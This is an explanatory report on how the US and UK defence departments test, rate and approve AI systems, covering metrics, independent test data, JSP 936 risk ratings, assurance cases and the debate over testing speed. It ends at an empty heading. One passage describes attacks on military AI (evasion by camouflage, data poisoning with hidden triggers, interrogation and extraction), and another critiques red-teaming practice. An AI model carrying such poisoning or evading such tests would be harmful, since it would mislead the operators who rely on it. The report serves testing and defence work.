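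The Department of Defense manual leaves most of the choice of metrics to each programme. A test strategy must include model metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and explain how the programme will derive others to suit its mission. A detector that never reports a ship can still score 99% for accuracy if only 1% of the images contain one. The requirement to tailor metrics protects a buyer from relying on such a figure only if somebody on the programme understands the problem.

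The rules are stricter about data. DoD distinguishes four datasets:

- Training data, from which the model learns. Testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data, which developers use to adjust the learning process.
- Test data, which developers and testers share so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way.
- Independent test data, which developers never see and which has no examples in common with the other three.

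The independent data must represent real operations and include some unfamiliar or faulty inputs. Without independent data, a supplier could train and test the detector on different images from the same few flights. Many test images would then be almost identical to training images, and the detector would seem better than it was. Testers may include synthetic images in the independent data, but their plans must state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic.

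DoD also tells testers to define criteria for whether the test itself is adequate. One possible measure is how much the test data differ from the training data. Another is whether the data contain the combinations of conditions that the system will meet in service. Suppose the navy cares about three kinds of weather (clear, haze and rain), three levels of light (day, dusk and night) and two sea states (calm and rough). These make 21 possible pairs:

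3 × 3 (weather and light) + 3 × 2 (weather and sea) + 3 × 2 (light and sea) = 21.

A test set of 50,000 images might contain none taken in haze at night, in rain at night or in rain on a rough sea, and so cover 18 of the 21 pairs, or 86%. An official who sees only the recall figure and the number of images would not know about these gaps. The coverage figure reveals them but weights every pair equally, even though the missing images may matter more than all the others if smugglers prefer hazy nights.

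The manual is less specific about statistical confidence. It calls for "robust statistical analysis" and an independent dataset that grows until it covers the relevant operating conditions "with statistical significance", but it sets no minimum number of tests or confidence level. A programme could therefore comply after 50 trials or after 5,000, although 50 would leave far more uncertainty about how often the system fails.

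For human performance, testers have to consider how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. They also evaluate whether users can predict its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For the drone, a tester might fog the camera without warning during a trial and measure how long the operator takes to notice that a lack of alerts no longer means there are no boats.

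Live-fire testers must include attacks aimed at the AI. In evasion, an opponent manipulates what the model sees, for example by painting a boat to resemble waves. In data poisoning, the opponent tampers with the data used to develop or test the model. Testers must also cover interrogation, in which the opponent questions the system to obtain information, and extraction, in which the opponent retrieves particular information using AI techniques. A navy could measure the effect of evasion as the difference in the model's recall between ordinary and painted boats. Poisoning is harder to measure with a single figure, because the damage may appear only when the attacker uses a particular trigger.

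Testers can examine only what the contract lets them see, so the manual instructs test organisations to help programme managers shape contracts. They should seek access to the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, and the model's structure, trained parameters and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the supplier's own results. They should also seek safety documents, software emulations of the system and descriptions of how its parts connect. Testers can use the training data to check whether the independent images are new to the model.

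The manual refers testers to the department's general rules on reporting and does not prescribe a summary for the decision-maker. The test strategy must include model cards, which record a model's capabilities, limits and performance, and data cards, which document datasets in a similar way. These cards are very useful to specialists, but a non-specialist official would still need someone to explain which entries matter for the decision.

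How closely programmes follow the manual now is uncertain, because DoD cut the staff of the office that issued it in 2025.

### Shared software for computing the metrics

Even two programmes that choose the same metric may calculate it differently. An object detector usually draws a box around each ship, and the tester decides how closely that box must match the ship's true position to count as a detection. The usual measure is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels long and 20 pixels high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 75 × 20 = 1,500 pixels and the total area is 2,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 2,500 pixels, so the measure is 0.6. The ship counts as found if the tester requires 0.5, but as missed if the tester requires 0.75. A detector that often places its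 boxes this way could have high recall at a threshold of 0.5 and low recall at 0.75.

To address such problems, DoD has the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a CDAO programme that supplies testing software. According to CDAO, the programme's products address model testing, the reproducibility and traceability of results, and the maturity of the testing software itself. If the navy and the air force use the same version of a tool with the same settings, a difference between their results cannot come from a difference in the calculation. An auditor can also repeat a test later to check the reported figure.

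Shared software helps most at the model layer, where a computer can run thousands of images through a detector overnight. It cannot replace the operators and patrol vessels needed for the later layers. It also makes a poor metric easier to repeat across many programmes, so the people who set its defaults have a good deal of influence.

Mystic Depot, an evaluation project planned by DoD and the intelligence agencies, would automate more of this work. DefenseScoop (2026), a news site covering military technology, reported that officials wanted the project's test harness to include continuous monitoring and to run even on computers with no outside connection. With such a tool, a programme could repeat its model tests after every update at little extra cost, but it could not do the same with its trials involving people.

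### Comparing programmes and limiting the number of figures

Mission-specific measures are hard to compare. The drone programme reports that its unit intercepts 51% of smugglers, and a translation programme says its analysts finish reports 30% faster. An official who can fund only one of them cannot tell from these figures which is the better purchase. Even similar products are hard to compare, because a ship detector tested on large ships in sunshine may outscore a better one tested on small boats in haze.

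The number of figures is a second difficulty. If a programme uses six measures, tests each in ten sets of conditions and reports both an average and a worst case, it produces 120 numbers for the model alone. The guidebook's advice adds to the problem, because failures scattered across ordinary conditions are hard to summarise. The Department of Defense acknowledges that giving operators and decision makers a concise description of where these failures occur is a new challenge.

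Testers have a good answer to the first objection when the systems do different jobs. DoD has no single score for comparing a submarine with a tank, so officials choose between them by judging what the country needs. A common AI score would still require that judgment but might hide it in the weights, as the ranking of systems A and B showed. Most officials also face a narrower decision, such as whether a particular drone is good enough to field. To decide that, they need to compare its results with its own requirement and with the method it would replace.

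Testers of similar products can standardise how they create measures and leave the choice of measures to each programme. The Mystic Depot proposals follow this approach. According to DefenseScoop, the method has to cover breaking a mission into tasks, establishing baselines, designing inputs, setting scoring criteria and validating the result. Two programmes that followed the same steps would still have different scores, but an official could see why they differed. Programmes can also add a shared test to their own. If the navy and the air force both ran their detectors on the same images, they could compare the models directly and still rely on mission trials to decide whether to field them. A shared test takes little extra work at the model layer, and it is hard to see a good reason for similar programmes not to run one.

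To manage the many test figures, DoD uses a planning tool called the integrated decision support key, which sets out the test evidence that each planned decision requires. The DoD manual requires a programme's test strategy to include one. For the drone, the decision to start sea trials might depend on recall in haze and the share of alerts that the radio delivers. The decision to buy 50 more drones might depend on the interception rate, the improvement over patrols without drones, and the worst conditions testers found. The official would see perhaps five figures at a time, and the others would remain available to specialists.

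This works if someone trustworthy picks the five measures. A programme manager whose career depends on fielding the drone has a reason to show the average recall and leave the haze figure in an appendix. Officials can reduce that temptation by agreeing the list before testing starts and requiring any later change to be approved by the operational test organisation, which does not answer to the programme manager. That organisation then needs enough staff who understand AI to notice when a figure is missing.

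## Rating risk and arguing for safety in UK defence policy

An official cannot calculate whether the drone is acceptable from five figures, even well-chosen ones. The drone may help a patrol intercept 51% of smugglers, but miss nearly half the boats in haze and occasionally lead an armed crew to board an innocent fishing boat. Whether that is acceptable depends on what patrols achieve now, how much harm a mistaken boarding does and who would be accountable for it.

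UK defence policy relies on judgment to argue that each use of AI is safe and to rate the risk that remains. The rating determines how senior the person who approves the use must be.

This approach has several advantages. Much of the evidence about an AI system, such as legal advice or an inspector's account of how a supplier collected its data, is not numerical and cannot be included in an average. Somebody also has to read the evidence from different specialists together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a US proposal, describes a security team that tests software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both might approve the robot without asking whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. A team that has to argue for the safety of the whole robot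 is more likely to consider that risk. Ratings also save senior people's time, because ministers cannot study the test results of every system, including chatbots in personnel offices.

### How JSP 936 rates risk

The main policy document is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers uses ranging from object detection in surveillance to language models in human resources. It excludes search engines, predictive text and, where the risk is low, common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Part 1 contains the rules, which use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

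Each use of AI gets its own rating, so a model used in two ways can have two ratings. The team assesses how much harm the use could do (its impact) and how likely that harm is. MOD calls the result an ethical risk rating. MOD's five ethical principles include reliability, which covers correct operation, robustness and security, so a detector's poor recall in haze can affect the rating.

| Rating | Who approves |
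|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry responsible, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, which can delegate the decision |

A system too cheap to reach ministers on price alone can therefore still reach them if it could do enough harm. For components rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. It must repeat the assessment when changes to the project alter the risk. If a system in service starts behaving unacceptably, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

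Who must approve a risk depends on the rating of its residual risk, which is the risk that remains when controls are in place and working as intended. Suppose the drone raises 300 false alerts a year and its operator rejects 95% of them. The team would rate the risk from the remaining 15, which could lead to a mistaken boarding. If a tired operator rejected only 70%, 90 would remain, six times as many. An official who sees a "moderate" rating should ask which controls it depends on and whether anyone has tested them under pressure.

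### The evidence that JSP 936 requires

Under MOD policy, a team must set performance targets for the conditions of use and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. MOD decided against using a scale of dependability.

Suppose the target is to find at least 85% of boats, and a detector finds 180 of 200 (90%) in a test. A detector can do well in a small test by luck, so its true rate may be lower. The tester can be 80% confident that the true rate is at least about 88%, and 99% confident that it is at least about 84%. The detector would therefore pass if 80% confidence were enough for counting fishing boats, but fail if a riskier use required 99%.

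Those percentages are invented, because Part 1 of JSP 936 sets no numerical thresholds. It does not specify a minimum recall, a minimum number of tests, or the probability at which a major risk becomes severe. Part 2 contains a risk assessment toolkit, but it is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams. A supplier therefore cannot work out its likely rating from public documents. Civil government has a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 UK and EU documents on AI assurance, found that the documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

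The omission is reasonable because no single threshold would suit both a personnel chatbot and a minehunter. But it also means that two teams with similar systems can demand very different evidence and both say they followed the policy.

One way to set a target without a universal threshold is to compare the AI with whatever it replaces. JSP 936 calls this showing "Globally At Least Equivalent" performance, and says it may be appropriate where the existing target is still acceptable. In the Ministry of Defence's example, AI replaces people who plan vehicle routes, and the risk of failure should be no greater than when people did the planning.

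The word "globally" suggests a comparison of totals, though Part 1 does not define it. Suppose human planners produce four dangerous routes in 1,000 journeys, two of them among the 500 night journeys. For the same journeys, the AI produces three, all at night. The AI passes on the total, but the rate of dangerous routes at night rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. A unit that mostly drives at night would be worse off, so a careful buyer would compare day and night separately. The buyer also has to say which planners set the standard and needs a reliable count of their mistakes, but many organisations have never counted them.

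Any such result applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the drone's domain is daylight with waves below two metres, the team must test it throughout that range, including at dusk and in waves of 1.9 metres. The team must also show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain, for example when fog covers the lens. A team that buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle has to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, since its designers may never have considered an enemy trying to deceive the camera.

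The team must set aside some data for a separate group to check the model independently. MOD calls these verification data, and they serve much the same purpose as the independent test data in the US manual. In JSP 936, however, "test data" means the set that developers use to decide when the model has trained enough. A supplier's report of 95% recall "on test data" may therefore be weaker evidence under JSP 936 than under the US manual.

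AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard as AI that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) develops itself. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated this to Parliament in October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). Putting this into practice is difficult because the supplier holds much of the evidence. Suppliers that build on open-source models or other companies' software must argue convincingly that this does not undermine confidence in their product. Where evidence is missing, MOD teams may have to do extra checks.

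The cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The fact that the ministry bought a system after November 2024 therefore does not guarantee that it meets every requirement.

### Model cards, system cards and senior officers

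To help teams produce the evidence, MOD's Defence AI Centre published the AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates. Its model cards, like those in the US manual, record a model's performance and limits to help another team decide whether to reuse it. A system card does a similar job for the whole system and its surroundings. The handbook also includes checklists for each stage of a project and routes for referring problems to senior officials. Suppliers will therefore need to provide more than a table of model scores.

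A model card can still be little more than advertising. Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people in government, industry and universities for *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, an Alan Turing Institute study. One government interviewee complained that people could "just write down an opinion on the model card". Powell and Oswald also criticised OpenAI's long, loosely structured system card for GPT-4, because readers could easily be convinced by its evidence and fail to notice what was missing.

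Their answer is a system card for AI from outside suppliers that becomes the assurance case once the supplier and the buyer have filled it in. It has six parts:

- a summary, which may mark areas of concern in red, amber or green
- the mission and legal basis, including the alternatives to AI that the buyer considered
- the supply chain, from training data to hardware
- performance and security
- ethical considerations
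- plans for training users, monitoring the system and reviewing the card.

Numbers remain an important part of this card. The performance section covers precision and recall at several settings, results on unfamiliar inputs and the rate of incidents in live use. It also includes the supplier's reasons for choosing each metric, which makes it harder to pick whichever one looks best. Powell and Oswald considered giving every system the same tests, which would make comparison easy, but worried that testing would become a tick-box exercise. They instead recommend a short list of approved methods, with advice on choosing among them. They do not treat ranking systems by score as part of assurance, so the card would complement the AI Model Arena rather than replace it. The card was a proposal that they wanted agencies to try on real purchases first.

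Responsible AI Senior Officers are in charge of putting JSP 936 into practice. Seventeen defence organisations have one, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, and each organisation must produce an annual statement of AI ethical assurance. The officers make sure that the right processes exist, but do not test or certify systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements. More than half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest difficulty reported was a shortage of suitably qualified staff, and organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. They can now use model cards and a government questionnaire for suppliers when purchasing, but the ministry does not say how many do.

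The ministry concluded from organisations' descriptions of themselves that governance was keeping pace with the use of AI. The report doesn't count the systems at each rating, so an outsider cannot tell how often a rating of severe stopped a purchase, or whether any system has received one. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow were more cautious when they reviewed the directive, JSP 936, in 2026. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and arguments are adequate, according to PulseAugur's news summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They considered JSP 936 a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and skills.

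Ministry of Defence leaders have since promised to develop the legal and ethical framework. In the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they also plan to explore tools that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tools could supply evidence much faster, but somebody would still have to judge whether the result was good enough for a particular use.

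### An assurance case from claim to evidence

Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. In their proposal for the US Department of Defense, every case starts with the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The team then plans and makes the case, and maintains it for as long as the system is in use. Much of the evidence can come from safety and security work that programmes already do, which should limit the extra paperwork.

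An invented case for the smuggler-spotting drone might begin with the claim that, in clear daylight, the drone helps the navy intercept more smugglers than it would with patrols alone, without unacceptable risk to other people at sea. The team has excluded haze because the model finds only 55% of boats in it. Four smaller claims support the main one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
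|---|---|---|
| The model finds boats in clear daylight | 97% recall on images that the developers never saw | All the images date from summer |
| The operator stops most false alerts | Operators rejected 95% of them in a trial | Trial shifts lasted four hours, but real ones last eight |
| The drone warns the operator when haze sets in | It gave a warning in 48 of 50 trials | Testers used artificial haze |
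| The navy intercepts more smugglers | 60% of test boats with the drone, 35% without it | Real smugglers may change their tactics |

The team also has to explain why these four claims are enough. A reviewer might ask for a fifth, because none of them covers what happens when a crew boards the wrong boat. The doubts can then become conditions of approval, such as summer use only and four-hour shifts. Reviewers might still rate the residual risk differently from the same test results. One who believes that mistaken boardings will be rare and mostly harmless might call it moderate, in which case the navy itself could approve the drone, while one who expects armed confrontations might call it major.

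A case like this needs updating whenever the drone changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI agents, points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. Autonomous AI can undermine all of these assumptions. The paper still counts assurance cases among the most important safeguards, but recommends that they record the events that would make them invalid. For the drone, retraining its model would be one such event.

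### Readiness levels

Defence buyers already use another kind of rating, the technology readiness level, which shows how far a technology has come from an idea to a proven product. The scale is ordinal, so the steps between levels are not necessarily equal. Moving from level 3 to 4 may take a month, while moving from 7 to 8 may take several years.

| Level | What the developer must have shown | A ship detector might have |
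|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Research showing that software can recognise shapes |
| 2 | A concept for using them | A design for finding ships |
| 3 | Proof that the concept can work | A first model that finds some ships |
| 4 | Components working in a laboratory | Good results on stored images |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | Good results on images from a drone's camera |
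| 6 | A prototype working in a relevant environment | A test flight over a coastal range |
| 7 | A prototype working in an operational environment | A trial with a patrol at sea |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed its tests | Formal acceptance by the navy |
| 9 | Success in real operations | Regular use on patrol |

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that technology readiness levels miss much of what matters for AI. A model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale does not directly measure the quality of the data, and operators may trust the system too much or too little at any level. A vision system rated level 9 after working well in the desert may struggle in the jungle with the same rating.

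They propose adding five criteria, each of which works as a gate on the way to deployment:

- Alignment: the system's behaviour stays within commanders' goals, the law and the rules for using force.
- Justified confidence: test results give good reason to trust the system, including under stress.
- Governance: somebody is accountable for the system, monitors it and can stop it.
- Data readiness: the training and test data are good enough for the mission.
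- Human readiness: users have the training and procedures they need.

The gates, like minimum scores in a ranking, stop excellent test results from making up for untrained operators, but somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. For alignment, Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints. As with searches for worst cases, the official would need to know how thoroughly the testers looked for violations. The level would be more informative if it always came with a version and a set of conditions, such as "level 7 for version 3 in clear daylight".

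### The faults of risk matrices

Officials usually produce ratings like those in JSP 936 with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Many organisations number the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Part 1 of JSP 936 does not show a matrix or explain how to combine likelihood and impact, so it is unclear whether MOD's teams multiply them. If they do, they are treating ordinal numbers as quantities, and the results can be badly wrong.

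In an invented matrix, each step in likelihood or impact represents a tenfold increase. Likelihood 1 is a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, and likelihood 3 is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Impact 3 is damage of £1 million to £10 million, and impact 5 is £100 million or more.

| | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected damage per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 in 400 | £2 million | £5,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
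| Risk B | 1 in 20,000 | £200 million | £10,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Risk B has twice the expected damage of risk A and could be catastrophic, but its score is little more than half as high. Adding the numbers would at least have given both a score of 6.

Very different risks can also fall in the same cell. In the cell for likelihood 3 and impact 3, expected damage ranges from £1,000 a year (1 in 1,000 × £1 million) to £100,000 a year (1 in 100 × £10 million). The kind of harm may differ too. A recruitment model that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants and a vehicle that might kill one pedestrian could both be rated "major", and the approver could not tell from the rating which harm to expect.

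Defenders of ratings can reply that JSP 936 uses them mainly to choose an approver. Confusing minor with moderate therefore changes little, because both ratings go to the same level for approval. MOD also gives special attention to AI used to apply physical force and to novel or contentious uses, so the matrix is not the only prompt for scrutiny. A more precise figure may not exist, since nobody can say whether a new system's yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 400 or 1 in 4,000. Giving a number to two decimal places would only hide this uncertainty.

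These are good replies when a rating is used to route a project to the right approver. They don't help at the boundary between moderate and major, where a team that wants a quick decision has a reason to choose moderate. They also don't justify using ratings to compare two suppliers. The approver can fix much of this by asking for a few lines beside the rating on what could happen, to whom, roughly how often (as a range), and which controls the estimate assumes.

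### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. One UK example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown for so long, and that they missed the danger that destroyed it.

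*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, answers a similar criticism from Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that under MOD standards from 1997, evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case". The paper calls this reading questionable because the ministry has detailed policies on managing equipment throughout its life. It adds that safety engineers themselves have long criticised cases that people write and then set aside. This is a fair defence of the policy but a weaker one of the practice, since the Nimrod's safety case was also produced in a system with detailed policies, and a biased team can update a case every year without correcting its bias.

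A better safeguard is to have different people write and judge the case. Powell and Oswald's system card requires this, and one of their interviewees warned that internal assessors may judge their own work too favourably. JSP 936 calls for a separate team to verify the model. It also recommends, but does not require, independent ethics assurance for large projects and those with significant ethical risk. Outside firms could do some of this work, although *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance and the demand for it.

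Reviews can also include a search for counter-evidence. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing defeaters. The doubts about the drone's summer images and short shifts are examples. An official who cannot judge the technical argument can still ask how many defeaters the team recorded, who raised them and how many remain open. If the safety case for a complicated system lists none, the team probably did not search thoroughly.

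Independent reviewers may still disagree with each other. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with potential users of such cases, notes that it is hard to write criteria objective enough for different auditors to reach the same result. Auditors also need to know both safety engineering and data science, and few people do. Stricter criteria would probably bring more agreement, but they would leave a team less free to concentrate on what matters for its own system.

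MOD could measure how far a rating depends on who writes it by giving the same case to two teams that do not confer. If both rate the drone moderate, the official has some reason to rely on the rating, but if one rates it moderate and the other severe, the official should see both ratings and the reasons for the difference. MOD does not appear to have published such a comparison for JSP 936, so nobody outside the ministry can say how large the effect is.

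## The objections that indicators give false assurance or slow delivery

Indicators would draw objections even with better tests and more independent reviewers. Some safety engineers think AI evaluations give officials more confidence than the evidence can support. Many military leaders and suppliers worry more about delay, because troops go without a useful system during testing. Since 2025 the US and UK governments have mostly acted on the concern about delay.

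### Borrowing the language of safety engineering

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. To an engineer, a system is safe if it does not harm people, the environment or important equipment beyond a level that society tolerates. AI developers often use "safety" to mean something else, such as whether a model does what people intend or has dangerous abilities. The smuggler-spotting drone could do what its designers intended and still send an armed crew to board a fishing boat.

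Somebody therefore has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide whether to accept them.

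Engineers can turn a tolerable risk into a target for each safety function in a system, using a scale such as safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

In the earlier assurance case, the drone warned its operator of haze in 48 of 50 trials. This 4% failure rate would put the warning at level 1. If the danger from unnoticed haze required level 3, the warning could fail no more than once in 1,000 times. An official who saw only the 96% success rate might think the warning was excellent.

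Engineers use verification and validation to show that a system meets its targets. Verification checks that the system meets its safety specifications, and validation checks that it does its job in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. Both require a stated use. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that design, and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West conclude that a model's scores on puzzles or other general tasks cannot show that it is fit to identify targets or sort intelligence.

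Khlaaf and West make a similar criticism of red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces harmful output, then adjusting its safeguards. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts on an intelligence chatbot and gets 10 harmful answers. The chatbot's failure rate in service could be far from 1%, because the team chose prompts likely to cause trouble. Khlaaf and West think developers need stress testing instead, in which engineers try inputs at the edge of what a system should handle and look for hazards in a particular use.

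They also object to how Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. On their reading, the company uses safety cases to set targets, whereas a traditional safety case shows that a system meets an existing target. A developer that both sets the target and shows that its product meets it can choose a target the product will meet.

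The last part of the argument is about why governments might accept weaker evidence. Without publicly agreed risk thresholds for AI, developers propose their own. Many of them also argue that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. If losing that race would be the worst outcome, almost any accident seems tolerable, and the accepted level of risk rises without any legislature voting on it. Khlaaf and West reply that Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race. They add that hurried adoption could help China, because commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems.

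### What the critics would require instead

Khlaaf and West want legislators, judges and civil society to agree on how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. Project teams would then apply established military safety standards to each use. One method is fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose Parliament decided that no more than 1 drone patrol in 10,000 should end with a crew boarding an innocent boat. Three things have to go wrong. The drone raises a false alert (on 20% of patrols), the operator accepts it (5% of the time), and the crew does not notice the mistake on arrival (2% of the time). If these failures are independent, the chance of a wrongful boarding is

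0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 patrols in 10,000.

The drone does not meet the threshold, and the calculation does not use the supplier's headline recall figure. The team could meet the threshold by halving the failure rate at any one of the three steps. It would also have to check that failures at the three steps are independent, since haze could mislead the drone, the operator and the crew on the same patrol.

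Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Under JSP 936, by contrast, a team can sometimes justify an AI system by showing that it is at least equivalent to what it replaces. Their concern is reasonable where one fault can affect many decisions at once. For example, ten copies of a route-planning model might all make the same mistake on the same night, which ten human planners rarely would. The comparison with human performance is still hard to ignore, because an official can use it to judge whether the change is likely to increase or reduce deaths overall.

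The usual reply to such critics is that imperfect measurement is better than none. An official who must choose a detector next month cannot wait for a national agreement on risk, which Khlaaf and West accept could take decades. A simple test can at least eliminate bad products, since a detector that misses half the ships in clear images is unlikely to be good enough in haze. Without the test, the official might have only the supplier's demonstration.

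This reply is convincing for low scores but much less so for high ones. A high score can do harm if an official relies on it and skips the tests that would have revealed a fault. Khlaaf and West do not measure how often this happens in procurement, and their most vivid example comes from military operations. Israeli forces in Gaza used an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data. It ignored phones switched off and children without phones, so the people relying on its estimate could have badly underestimated the danger to civilians.

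Khlaaf and West also doubted that the models of the time could handle situations unlike their training data. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this objection is weaker now. Their main argument does not depend on it, because buyers still need evidence of how often even a very capable model fails at a particular job.

### The case for buying faster

Supporters of faster procurement point to soldiers who are waiting for equipment, mainly in Ukraine. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukraine uses drones with AI that can carry out part of an attack alone. Goussac and Boulanin write that such an advantage can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. A drone that spent two years in testing might therefore be useless by the time soldiers receive it.

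Ukraine has moved much of the buying decision to the front line. Brave1, a state programme, runs an online marketplace where military units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. The lack of precise information also makes it hard to judge how much difference AI has made in the war.

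DoD, writing as the Department of War (2026), adopted the case for speed in an AI strategy dated 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing, certification, and slow contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

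Hegseth's strategy changed the criteria for buying AI models, though it neither set nor abolished a minimum test score. DoD wants users to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", to be used as another primary criterion. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, in principle including much of the department's guidance on testing AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer for programme managers, calls the strategy "an unambiguous mandate for wartime speeds of AI adoption".

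Thirty days is long enough to run a new model through thousands of stored images, but probably too short for a proper trial with operators and patrol vessels. The speed measures could also reward the wrong team. If one team fields an update in 20 days and another takes 50 because it found and fixed a dangerous fault, the first team scores better.

### Cuts to the operational test office

DoD had already reduced the number of people who check test evidence. Hegseth's memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 27 May 2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

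The office previously had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), although CBS News gives a higher figure for civilians alone. The order also removed 100 to 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

The cuts did not change the evidence required by law, but the office can no longer examine it as closely. CBS News reports that a weapon system still needs the office's approval before full production. In 2023 the department's testing oversight list had about 270 programmes. If the list stayed that long, each remaining member of staff would have six programmes to follow, compared with roughly one for each member of staff or contractor before the cuts. An overstretched reviewer may accept a supplier's average recall without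 asking for the results in haze.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous" in a letter to Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's commentary *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. It is too early to check that prediction, because faults that reviewers miss may take years to appear.

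### The UK's three-month route

The Ministry of Defence's three-month route for software and AI, open since April 2026, likewise speeds up purchases without formally lowering the standard of evidence, since JSP 936 still applies. But CSIS found that MOD had not turned the directive's requirements for monitoring AI in service into concrete contract terms, and that its buyers often lack the expertise to judge a supplier's evidence. A shorter deadline makes both problems harder to manage.

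A short deadline also limits what a team can test. One doubt in the drone's assurance case was that all the test images were taken in summer. A team with three months cannot wait for winter, so it would have to restrict the drone to summer use, rely on the supplier's winter images or accept the doubt.

The gain in speed may be smaller than it seems, because the previous average of 6.5 years covered all contracts above £20 million, which would include ships and aircraft as well as software. A fair comparison would use earlier software purchases of similar size.

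### Does testing cause delay?

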